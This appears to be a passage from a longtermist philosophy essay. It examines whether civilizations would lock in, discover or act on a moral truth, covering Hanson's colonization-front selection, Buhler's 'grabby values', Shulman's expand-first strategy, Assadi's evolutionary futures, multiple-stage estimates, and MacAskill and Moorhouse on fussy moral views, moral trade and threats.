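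Someone could lock in their values forever without having the power to do so at the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", an idea he returned to in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025). It resembles the case above in which the risk of change halves every century, and the 98% applies equally to false and true views. He roughly estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. This estimate is his personal judgement and isn't derived from a model.

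The effect of timing is easy to calculate for the civilization that leaves the truth at 1% and finds it at 4%. Suppose that it starts without the truth and that in each century there is also some fixed chance that it locks in whatever view it then holds:

| Chance of lock-in per century | Chance that it locks in the truth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 79% |

Waiting longer would raise the last figure only to 80%, because a civilization that is still drifting may be away from the truth when lock-in occurs.

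The table assumes that people are equally likely to lock in a true view and a false one. They may be more likely to lock in whatever they are surest of, even if it is false. The Romans, for example, were sure of their values. MacAskill notes that it can seem reckless *not* to lock in one's values, since a fascist regime might take over later. But a fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy. MacAskill also thinks a dictator would be less likely to reflect at length, because nobody could make him justify his views.

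On the other hand, a false view may be harder to preserve if moral realism is true and inquiry tends to lead towards the truth. Only a civilization with a false view would then have to stop its philosophers from arguing in order to keep its view. Finnveden and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, saying that if all philosophically ambitious institutions would eventually converge, only those that refused to pursue some questions could keep a wide variety of values fixed.

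This is the best reason to expect belief in the truth to outlast false views, but it holds only if inquiry favours the truth and people with false views keep inquiring. Street's argument gives us reason to doubt the first condition. The second might fail too. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could remain stable by preventing philosophical progress altogether, and a rich enough civilization might hardly notice the loss.

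A civilization could also try to fix the conditions for inquiry and leave the answer open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist all changes except those made in ways it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill similarly aims for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. This would be much safer than fixing an answer while the civilization was still wrong about the forests. But once it was right, later generations could still argue themselves out of the truth. To prevent that, the civilization would eventually have to decide that it had reflected enough, and it might feel just as ready to do so if it had settled on a mistake.

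## Would agents who follow the moral truth be outcompeted?

A civilization could find the moral truth and always act on it correctly, but the truth might still have little effect on the universe because others with different aims had taken nearly everything. The same could happen within a civilization. If a few settlements want only to found more settlements, and they keep outgrowing the ones that care what minds feel, they will eventually hold most of the territory, even if nobody changes their mind. This is a selection effect, in which some values become more common because the people who hold them survive, grow or expand more.

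### Hanson's frontier

Hanson (1998) used economic theory in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* to predict how interstellar colonists would behave. In his model, colonies launch probes towards stars and other places with resources. Nobody can enforce property rights, so whoever reaches a place first keeps it. Colonies have different goals and are free to pursue them, and colonization lasts long enough for these differences to matter.

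Suppose that a colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds, and two of them usually survive to found new colonies. It could instead launch earlier, when it has the resources for only half as many seeds, and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead of everyone who waited and become the new front. Hanson concluded that this continues until colonies have nothing left to give up for speed, and the front becomes stable when only one seed from each colony survives on average. A colony there that devoted any resources to happy minds or old forests would fall behind.

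Hanson compared the colonization front to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He admitted he had not modelled property rights, coordination between colonies, or changes in what colonists want once they fall behind.

Some astronomers expected selection to favour ethical civilizations. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that only civilizations that overcame their drive for material growth would survive, so the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations." Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves soon after they invent powerful enough weapons. That could well remove some of the most reckless ones. But a civilization can be peaceful at home and still want to settle every empty star system it can reach, and a single expansionist civilization could fill the space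 that the others left empty.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom worried that evolutionary competition could keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. For example, uploaded minds might save money by handing over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy was as active as ever but nobody in it was conscious. If only experience matters, everything of value would be lost without anyone having chosen it. Bostrom thought that preventing such outcomes might require a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level with no serious rivals.

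### Denmark and France

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Buhler generalises Hanson's idea. Some values lead to more expansion than others, so all else being equal, we should expect these "grabby" values to be more common among those who control the most resources. Buhler considers this trivially true but is quite uncertain how strong the effect is.

*What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* gives the example of a race between two countries. Denmark wants to follow the moral truth, which is to maximize the amount of something valuable minus the amount of something disvaluable. France wants, roughly, to occupy as much space as it can. France can put all its resources into expansion and weapons, while Denmark also has to devote some to what Buhler calls "colonization safety", which means making sure that its colonies end up doing what the moral truth requires. Denmark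 might even conclude that it should stay at home because a conflict with France or with aliens would do too much harm.

The example assumes that the moral truth doesn't give Denmark a good reason to expand. If morality requires creating as many happy lives as possible, Denmark will want territory nearly as much as France does, but if it mostly requires avoiding harm, Denmark is in a much worse position. Buhler doubts that the moral truth is close to the most expansionist goals a civilization could have, and he sees no reason to think that being true would make a moral theory competitive.

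He expects selection to act both within civilizations and between them. It has more opportunity to act within a civilization, where many groups can compete for a long time. But if a civilization locks in its values early, only selection between civilizations is left.

One reader thought both effects were weak, noting that the people now trying to control AGI seem greedier for influence than average, but not drastically. Buhler answered that the race for space has not really begun, and that once it has, he expects reckless settlers to beat careful ones. If careful people joined a reckless project to make it safer, he thinks they would be pushed out for slowing it down or would stop objecting.

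### What a small advantage is worth

Over a long enough time, even a tiny difference in growth rates can be decisive. Suppose Denmark and France start with equal resources and both grow exponentially, but France's growth rate is 0.01 percentage points a year higher. After 100,000 years, France will have e^(0.0001 × 100,000) = e^10, or about 22,000, times as much as Denmark. Even if France had started with only a thousandth of the total, it would end up with about 96%.

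But nothing can grow exponentially for that long. At 1% a year, resources would multiply by about 10^434 in 100,000 years, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. If nobody can travel faster than light, a civilization can at best fill a sphere whose radius grows at the speed of light. The sphere's volume grows with the cube of time, so after *t* years its annual growth rate is about 3/*t*. After 30,000 years the rate is 0.01%, and it keeps falling. From then on, France could not keep growing 0.01 percentage points faster than Denmark, because its territory would be growing by less than 0.01% a year in total.

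A reader of Buhler's post argued that if good enough engines exist, even a slightly expansionist civilization will travel at nearly the speed of light, and a fanatical one can't go much faster. Suppose that France expands at 99% of the speed of light and Denmark at 98%, each into its own empty region. France's territory will have about 3% more volume than Denmark's, because (99/98)^3 is about 1.03, and this percentage will not grow with time.

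That is much less alarming than 22,000, but it assumes they do not want the same stars. Suppose they both start from Earth and can travel equally fast, but Denmark first spends a thousand years checking its probes. If France sends probes everywhere in the meantime, it will reach each star a thousand years before Denmark, and under Hanson's rule it will keep them all. If the two countries had started on planets a billion light years apart, the same delay would have moved the border between them by only 500 light years. So the speed limit protects a careful civilization well from distant rivals, but does little to protect it from rivals at home.

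It also doesn't protect land that people have already settled. If France can seize or buy Danish systems, its share can keep growing after both countries have stopped expanding.

### Expand first, be good later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued that Denmark would hardly fall behind. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations, the Eudaimonians and the Locusts. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could copy the Locusts' strategy until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then start building those homes.

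In the meantime, their only disadvantage would be having to carry instructions to produce welfare later. A probe that can cross space and build more probes already needs an enormous store of information for navigation and engineering. Shulman estimated that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this store and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. Random differences, such as the distances between stars or collisions with dust, would matter far more.

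Because the universe is expanding, this penalty is too small to matter. Distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to catch, so probes can compete only for those within a few billion light years, and the race ends before the slower probes lose much. If space were endless and full of unclaimed resources, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and shut them out. The pressure to waste resources on speed also falls as the reachable universe fills up, because there is less left to claim.

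Hanson agreed that this could work for anyone who controlled a large part of the early frontier, but he said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. The probes would also have to keep their instructions intact, and he expected digital error correction to make harmful mutations far rarer than in living things.

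Denmark could also instruct the probes to obey orders sent after launch. It would then not need to finish its moral philosophy before launching them. It would still have to decide whose orders the probes should obey, but that is a smaller task than working out everything that matters.

Buhler thinks Shulman's argument is "far from unassailable". It is strongest if the moral truth is only about how much good there is in the end, because then any loss from what Denmark does in the first billion years is small compared with what it gains. The argument is much weaker if morality also restricts what people may do along the way. Denmark might not be allowed to take a system that its inhabitants want to keep, or to use up a planet's only forest for fuel, even if France does both.

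One of Buhler's readers gave a similar example. Suppose that a civilization can reach the highest level of technology only by running programs that suffer. Civilizations that refuse to run them will lose to those that don't care about the suffering and to those that care but accept it in order to win. A civilization with scruples could choose a different route if many lead to the same technology, but nobody knows how many there are.

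The Eudaimonians would also have to defend the star systems they had taken. If every system needed a large army for as long as Locusts existed, there might be no resources left for happiness. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders, and that a system under threat could at least use its resources quickly. Using resources quickly would work for running happy digital minds, but not for a civilization that wanted its people to live for trillions of years.

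### Far behind the frontier

Hanson's argument is mainly about the front, and he pointed out that most of the colonised universe will eventually be far behind it. Another reader of Buhler's work argued that people in this interior would be descended from fast expanders but would not face the same pressure, because they would have no empty stars nearby to race for. Selection there might instead favour surviving long and using materials efficiently.

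Hanson found a partly similar pattern in his model, where each generation values being close to the front less than the one before it and stays longer before sending out seeds. But he assumed that colonists kept their ancestors' wishes, so he expected the few left behind to try to catch up as quickly as possible rather than build stable civilizations.

Colonization may not select strongly for expansionist values everywhere. If the colonists' values are fixed, selection has little variation to act on, and most people will end up about as expansionist as the most expansionist of the first colonists, but no more so. If their values change easily, selection at the frontier can be strong, but people in the interior can also change and may stop caring about the frontier.

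The same reader argued that selection can't be intense at every level at once. A civilization that uses all its surplus to expand has nothing left for competition between its own members, and vice versa. Our bodies depend on holding back competition between cells, and as the reader put it, "cancer cells don't build spaceships." Buhler replied that he needed to think and read more about both this and the weaker selection pressure in the interior.

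People in the interior might still have plenty of resources to use. In Hanson's model, colonists in a hurry ignore resources that can't support fast growth, which may include most starlight and most of the mass of stars. A slower civilization could live on these for a very long time. Weak selection would give its people room to care about things other than expansion, but they would still have to find the moral truth and be motivated by it.

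### Patience

Selection may even favour some altruists. In 2013 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that people who care about the distant future will save more than people who care mainly about themselves, and so will control a growing share of resources.

Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth. Selfish people spend 3% of their wealth each year and reinvest 2%, while patient altruists spend 1% and reinvest 4%. The altruists' wealth then grows 2 percentage points a year faster, and after 500 years the ratio of their wealth to the selfish people's will have grown by a factor of e^(0.02 × 500) = e^10, or about 22,000, the same as before. The altruists can do this without deceiving or attacking anyone, just by waiting longer to spend their wealth than other people are willing to.

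This is a good reply to the worry that selfish people will always win, but patience helps with almost any large, distant goal. A patient Locust will save as much as a patient altruist, and so will someone who wants to cover a galaxy with shrines. Hanson's colonists will also wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep up with the moving front. So saving helps altruists accumulate more than people who want to enjoy themselves now, but not more than equally patient people with other goals.

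Altruists may also have reasons to spend early. If people are suffering today, a moral truth about suffering may require helping them before investing in the next million years. Altruists who save must also eventually use their savings to do good, and a group that for ten thousand years has chosen leaders who are good at saving may have trouble choosing one who will spend.

### Does becoming powerful require philosophy?

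Wei Dai suggests that philosophy helps civilizations become powerful, and that powerful civilizations must also be moved by its results. If he is right, and philosophy also leads to the moral truth, the civilizations that ignore that truth will tend to be the weak ones, which would reverse the selection argument. Dai's evidence is that philosophy seems to have helped the West become dominant, for example through the invention of logic and science. He also mentions acausal trade, a speculative idea about how agents who can't communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other. A civilization that discovered such things and acted on them could have a large advantage. Dai says he is very uncertain about all this and has little idea what doing philosophy consists of.

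Buhler admitted that he had not seriously considered this. He accepted that selection might favour agents who follow the moral truth, and that this effect might be stronger than the selection he had described. But he still expected some sophisticated civilizations to have simple aims, such as maximizing life or expanding for its own sake, and to be better at taking over. Others might start with the right values and drift away from them without losing much power.

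Another reader objected to the historical example because the West's rise to dominance involved genocides in the Americas, colonial conquest and two world wars, and farm animals now seem to be treated worse than before. Science made Western countries powerful by giving them accurate beliefs about the world, which let them build better ships and guns.

The history suggests that acting on good reasoning about means is very useful. A Locust that ignored logic or probability theory would build bad probes and lose. It is much less clear that the Locust would lose by ignoring an argument that expansion is not worth wanting. It would do better, at least in the competition to expand, than a rival that accepted the argument and stopped. Dai's reply therefore works only if the two kinds of reasoning are hard to separate, so that any mind good enough at reasoning about means will also reason well about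 what is worth wanting and act on its conclusions. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's view of reason somewhat supports the idea that the two abilities occur together, but it has little bearing on whether every such mind would act on its moral conclusions.

A more modest version of Dai's idea seems easier to defend. One of Buhler's readers observed that people who are still looking for the moral truth have a reason to avoid extinction, since they must survive to keep looking, and that settling other planets probably makes extinction less likely. Caring about the truth would therefore give them a reason to expand even before they knew what was right, though it would not make them stronger than the Locusts.

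### Selection before the first starship

A lot of selection may happen before anyone leaves their planet. In 2025 Maxime Riché reviewed the pressures that might determine who shapes spacefaring civilizations, and described a series of races in which the winner takes almost everything. Some kinds of life produce spacefaring civilizations sooner than others, and carbon-based life in water may be the fastest. Certain planets suit it best, and one species comes to dominate each planet. Regions with good farmland and transport then get ahead, followed by societies that reward invention, companies that can build AI, and finally the few individuals who influence the first superintelligent systems. Riché thinks that for humanity these might be the ten most influential people in AI, or perhaps the top ten thousand.

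He also lists ways species might come to resemble one another. Creatures that help their relatives, return favours or care about their reputations can do better than those that don't, and cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones. Civilizations that cooperate badly may destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons, which is partly what Sagan and Newman expected. Riché concludes that the beings who shape the largest civilizations may be more alike than people usually assume, though he does not claim that they would share our values.

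He acknowledges that his review is shallow and one-sided. He presents the case for similarity without the arguments against it, and he says some of his filters are speculative. His account of most of the later races also relies on the history of one planet. If he is right, we have some reason to expect aliens to understand promises and fairness. But nothing in these races rewards a moral view for being true. The last races reward wealth, influence and speed, so someone who stopped for a century to work out what was right would probably lose them.

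### An evolutionary future

Whether selection ultimately decides which agents prevail depends partly on whether anyone can stop the competition. Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The personalities he described range from those who would strip their surroundings as fast as possible to those who would disturb them as little as they could.

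Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Competition that people set up on purpose, as in elections or markets, does not count. An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad, since people might not have chosen well themselves.

His main historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers could, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi says it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

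People today may underestimate competitive pressures, because many of us live far above subsistence and can keep customs that don't help us compete. Technology also changes so fast that selection has little time to spread what works best at one level of technology before the next arrives. Assadi thinks both conditions could change. Wealth per person can't grow forever on limited resources, and if technology eventually stops improving, competition could have millions of years to remove whatever is not useful.

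He describes three things that could prevent an evolutionary future:

1. **A world government** could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. It would have to last, because a government that collapsed after a million years would have controlled only a small part of the future. It also could not prevent competition with other civilizations. In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler cites estimates by Hanson and Tristan Cook on which an expanding humanity should expect to meet expanding aliens eventually.
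2. **Strong coordination** could let separate powers agree not to compete in harmful ways. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided the sea into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day, and they enforced these rules themselves. States often fail to make such agreements because they can't verify what others tell them or trust others to keep their word. Better lie detection could help with the first problem, and money held as security could help with the second.
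3. **A strong defensive advantage** could let groups ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for a long time partly because farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in a similar way.

Moral truth could affect the competition itself by making strong coordination easier. Assadi notes that if rational inquiry can discover moral facts, people may come to share more aims, which would make it easier for them to cooperate. For example, France might then accept Danish rules without losing a war. But the agreement would have to come early and include nearly everyone able to expand.

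Shulman's strategy can use the third condition. The Eudaimonians compete as hard as anyone until they are safe, and then live as they like. Assadi mentions this possibility but is unsure whether technology will favour defence in the long run, or whether people will be willing to wait.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, the chance of one must be at least the chance that all three fail. Assadi writes this as a product, in which each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed:

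P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

He gives no numbers. If, for illustration, the three probabilities are 60%, 70% and 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%. This assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. If there is a 10% chance that it won't, the figure falls to about 19%.

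The second probability is easy to underestimate. A world may have failed to form a government because its members distrust one another, and that distrust would also make other agreements harder. If the second probability is 90%, the lower bound rises from 21% to 27%. If all three probabilities are equal, the lower bound falls below 1% only for someone who is nearly 80% confident that each condition would hold even if the earlier ones had failed. Assadi argues that few people have good grounds for such confidence.

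The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that one of the three conditions is necessary. If the Eudaimonians lose only a hundredth of a light year in 10 billion, competition might continue forever without much effect on who owns what. Preventing an evolutionary future also does not ensure a good one. A world government could stop France from outgrowing Denmark and still enforce a false moral view for the next billion years.

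## What happens if the conditions are only partly met?

Buhler's list has seven conditions, and a civilization that fails any of them does not fully act on the moral truth. If each condition is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.8^7, or about 21%. For all seven to have an even chance of holding, each would have to be about 91% likely.

That argument has two weaknesses. The conditions are probably not independent, and a civilization that fails some of them might still do a lot of good.

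### When one cause affects several conditions

Wei Dai suggests that powerful civilizations must be good at philosophy and moved by its results. If so, the last five conditions would have a common cause. Suppose a civilization is equally likely to be philosophically strong or weak, and that each condition independently has a 95% chance of holding in a strong one and a 30% chance in a weak one. A strong civilization then meets all five with probability 0.95^5, or 77%, and a weak one with probability 0.3^5, or 0.2%. The average is about 39%. Each condition holds 62.5% of the time overall, so ignoring the common cause and treating the five as independent would give 0.625^5, which is under 10%.

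The two answers differ because each condition that holds is evidence that the next will too. At first, the third condition is 62.5% likely to hold. If it does, the civilization is probably a strong one, and the fourth is 79% likely. Once four of the five have held, the last is 94% likely.

A civilization cannot create a moral truth by being good at philosophy. If there is a 60% chance that such a truth exists, and a 70% chance that some mind could discover it if it does, then a civilization certain to meet the other five conditions would have only a 42% chance of success. If its chance of meeting those five is 39%, its overall chance of success is about 16%.

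Conditions can also work against each other. Suppose an open civilization has a 90% chance of finding the truth but only a 20% chance of keeping to it, while a closed one has a 20% chance of finding it and a 90% chance of keeping whatever it has. Each kind has an 18% chance of finding the truth and keeping to it. Averaging each condition's chances across the two kinds and then multiplying the averages would give about 30%. So assuming independence can make the estimate too high as well as too low, and it is hard to say which error is larger without knowing what civilizations are like.

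### Counting stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had got through four. Silver's figures now implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this forecast to show how people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Silver may have been right that the nomination was unlikely in advance, and he more likely went wrong on the last two stages. If Trump got that far, he would have to be a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and it is hard to revise an opinion enough when only imagining a surprise. One stage also turned out to be unnecessary, because Trump won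 enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention.

People also tend to choose middling probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% for any one stage will give any ten-stage event a chance of at most 11%, however likely it really is. This is a danger with Buhler's list, because he could easily have made it longer or shorter. For example, he could have combined finding something that looks like the moral truth with its actually being the moral truth. Combining two conditions should not change the answer, but it will if people give the combined condition the same 80% they would have given each part.

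Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the multiple-stage fallacy, recommends never using this method, but that advice seems too strong. A commenter on *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* asked whether the fallacy is dividing an event into stages or making the mistakes Yudkowsky describes, and only the second is an error.

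There is also a bias in the other direction. Farnam Street quotes a 1974 text by Daniel Kahneman, according to which people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen because they start from the chance of a single one and don't adjust it enough. So a direct guess at how likely a civilization is to act on the moral truth may be too high, while an estimate made one condition at a time may be too low.

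Alternative routes, which Silver partly overlooked, hardly matter if the question is whether a civilization will knowingly follow the moral truth forever, because most of Buhler's conditions are part of what that means. But these routes matter a great deal if the question is whether the future will be good by the standard of the moral truth. A civilization might reach such a future with only a little moral insight, because a few of its members had some, or by accident. It is also easy to give these routes too much weight. As *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out, anyone who lists enough routes and slightly overestimates each can make almost anything look likely.

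### Doing some of what is right

One reader of *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* objected that an agent can fail to follow the moral truth perfectly and still be influenced by it. Humans fail the last four of Buhler's conditions, but moral facts occasionally influence them in ways that matter. Buhler agreed and said he had not meant to deny this, but added that the more complex or fragile the moral truth is, the further from it we should expect people's actions to be.

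If the moral truth has only a little influence on a civilization, how much that influence is worth depends on what the truth is. If it is only that suffering is bad, a civilization that halfheartedly got rid of 70% of its suffering would have done 70% of what mattered. If instead a single, very specific kind of experience is good and everything else is worthless, a civilization that built trillions of minds with a slightly different experience would have achieved nothing of value, even if it had tried much harder than the first one.

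Buhler's reply is convincing in the second case but not in the first. Most people would probably guess that morality is more like the first case.

### Value as a product of factors

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very few futures are "mostly great" unless people deliberately try to bring about the best one. They give human extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future" a value of 1, where the best feasible future is what humanity would get if things went better than in 99.99% of cases. A future as good as a coin toss between those two has a value of 0.5, and any future above 0.5 is mostly great.

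One of their reasons is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that high scores on some can't make up for a very low score on another. Suppose again that only experience matters. The invented civilization's success then depends on what share of its resources it spends on minds, what share of those minds can feel, how good their experiences are compared with the best possible ones, and how much of the available time it keeps this up. If it scores 90% on all four, it achieves 0.9^4, or about 66%, of what it could have. If it scores 100% on three but only 2% of its minds can feel, it achieves 2%, although its average score is over 75%.

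MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average value is only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them has a value of about 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures have at least half that value.

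They compare this to how well a person's life goes. Someone may have good health, close friends and enough money, but also severe depression. She is only one problem away from having one of the best lives anyone has today, yet her wellbeing may be closer to average.

The model assumes that the factors are independent, which is open to the same doubt as before. A civilization may get one factor right because it is careful and honest, in which case it will probably do well on the others. If all five factors always had the same score, the average product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, instead of 0.03. That is still far below 0.5, so a common cause weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

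A low number can also mislead. A contributor to *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one must be barren or hollow. Everyone in such a future could be delighted to be alive. Even without any harm or pain, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

### Which moral views are easier to satisfy

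Whether the target really is small depends on which moral view is true. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if it counts few futures as mostly great and "easygoing" if it counts many. They compare several views by how value grows as a civilization uses more resources:

| View | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Most of the reachable universe, used for almost exactly the best thing |
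| There is a limit to how good the whole universe can be | In practice, the same |
| There is a limit to how much good humanity can add, and good and bad count separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| There is a limit to how much good humanity can add, and one first subtracts the bad from the good | A large enough surplus of good |

On the first view, a perfect civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what it could have, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To come close to its potential, a civilization would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses are far better than almost all the others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They doubt he meant it literally, but they suspect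 that other kinds of minds could have experiences that exceed ours by more than Russell's best hours exceeded his ordinary ones.

The second view probably makes nearly the same demands as the first, even though it sounds more modest. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilizations, that humanity can change its total value only very slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually levels off is almost a straight line.

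The third view is easy to satisfy when it comes to good things. Suppose one star system full of happy people gets humanity halfway to the maximum, and bad things work the same way. A civilization with 10^22 star systems would then have practically all the good that counts. But if just one of those systems were full of misery, it would subtract half of the maximum, and nothing good elsewhere could make up for it.

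Only the last view is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence of its own. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out some number of happy galaxies, so that the future is no better than extinction. Adding one happy star system would then make the future mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the moral truth is probably fussy, because the easygoing views are few and have serious problems. But they admit that this is not intuitively obvious. Accepting a fussy view means hoping for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction, rather than a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. (They point out that one could hope for the gamble and still think it wrong to choose it.) A critic could say that no sensible person would hope for that gamble, so fussy views must be false. This argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if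 the critic had a better easygoing view to offer.

Their argument also considers only how good outcomes are. If the moral truth mostly consists of things people must not do to each other, such as killing and enslaving, a civilization might follow it perfectly without leaving its own planet.

### Buying what you care about

Even if only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, not everybody has to aim for one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if humanity reaches a mostly great future, it will most likely be because a minority finds the right moral view, cares about it and makes deals with everyone else. The minority could be as small as one person in a million, which today would be about 8,000 people.

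The idea of "moral trade" comes from a 2015 paper by Toby Ord. In an ordinary trade, both sides get something they want for themselves. In a moral trade, at least one side gets something it thinks will make the world better. For example, suppose Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. If Bob starts recycling in exchange for Annie not dropping litter, they will both think the world has improved.

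*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a dispute much like the one about the old forests. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to prevent the suffering of wild animals, even if this means eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning complete control. If winning is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth 0, fighting is worth an average of 50 to each. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The two sides could therefore agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. If the ecologists think the result is 60% as good as a complete victory, both sides get 60 for certain.

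A small minority can gain even more if it wants things that others hardly care about. Suppose the invented civilization has 400 star systems, and a group that cares only about happy minds owns four of them, or 1%. One of the four is near the home world. Everyone else would give up to 100 distant systems for one more system in that region. The group doesn't care where its minds live, so it trades its system there for 50 distant ones. It now has 53 systems, or about 13% of the total, and the others are also better off.

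Differences in patience can help in the same way. People who do not mind waiting to use a star system can let others use it first. Sometimes two groups can even share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create minds that have plenty of both. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such views "resource-compatible".

They are much less optimistic about trade between groups that each want as much as possible of one very specific thing. Two groups that want to fill the universe with different kinds of pleasure have little to offer each other, because each would have to give up a star system for every one it gained. So a group may find it easier to trade with people whose values are completely different than with people who nearly agree with it. For example, two people who care only about worship, but worship different gods, have less to trade with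 each other than either has with an environmentalist.

So a lot depends on how many other people have limitless wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in a thousand of the people whose wants grow roughly in proportion to their resources. The other altruists may be wrong about what is good, and the group that is right would have to share the remaining universe with all of them.

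Some people would refuse to trade at all. Tomasik mentions agents who value large amounts disproportionately. Suppose someone thinks that a brain twice as large is four times as valuable. If she gets half of all matter for certain, she can build a brain worth a quarter of the maximum. Fighting for all of it with even odds has an expected value of half the maximum, so she will prefer to fight. Others may treat something as sacred, and offering them money for it tends to make them less willing to compromise. If the forest lovers feel this way about old trees, the minority would have to offer them something else they hold sacred.

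It is also unclear how often people will make the deals open to them. Ord suggested in 2008 that charities for and against gun control could each redirect the same amount of money to a cause they both support. The political balance would stay the same, and the shared cause would get the money. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranges this. He suggests that each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, and that donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy.

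MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make trade easier, because it could negotiate on everyone's behalf with little effort and might make it possible to write contracts that nobody can break. But Tomasik points out that it would be very hard to check whether a group in a distant galaxy was keeping its side of a bargain, since the group could destroy the inspectors. He thinks the easiest time to divide up the universe is before anyone sends out the first probes. The groups would then have to keep their values and their promises for billions of years, though.

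### Threats and concentrated power

The freedom to bargain also lets people make threats. Suppose the people who care about happy minds have their 53 star systems, and a neighbour threatens to create a billion minds in agony unless they hand over 40 of those systems. The neighbour has no interest in agony and chose this threat because they hate it. If they refuse and he carries it out, the result is terrible. If they give in, they lose most of what they gained from trade.

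People who are moved by the moral truth may be especially vulnerable to extortion. A threat to create suffering minds would not work on someone who cared only about forests. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they would tend to lose resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of how much damage threats could do. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats possible, and the rest as well as possible. If bad things matter as much as good things, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of the best possible. But if bad things matter 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction.

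The result depends heavily on that weight. In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that someone who is unsure which moral view is right should give bad things roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. The same threats would then reduce the value of the future to between 0.95 and 0.89, which is a serious loss but far from a disaster. He and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in much depth. Little has been published on the subject, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

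Laws might not solve the problem. Most countries already ban blackmail, but current laws don't cover every threat of this kind, and it might be hard to say exactly which ones they should cover. A group that expected to profit from threats would also have no reason to agree to a ban.

Trade also requires that someone with the right view has something to trade. Suppose one person in a thousand has the right view. If a million people share power, about a thousand of them will be able to bargain for what is right. If ten people hold all the power, and each is as likely as anyone else to be right, the chance that at least one of them has the right view is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. Concentrated power would be less worrying if nearly everyone who reflected reached the truth, but then trade would hardly be necessary.

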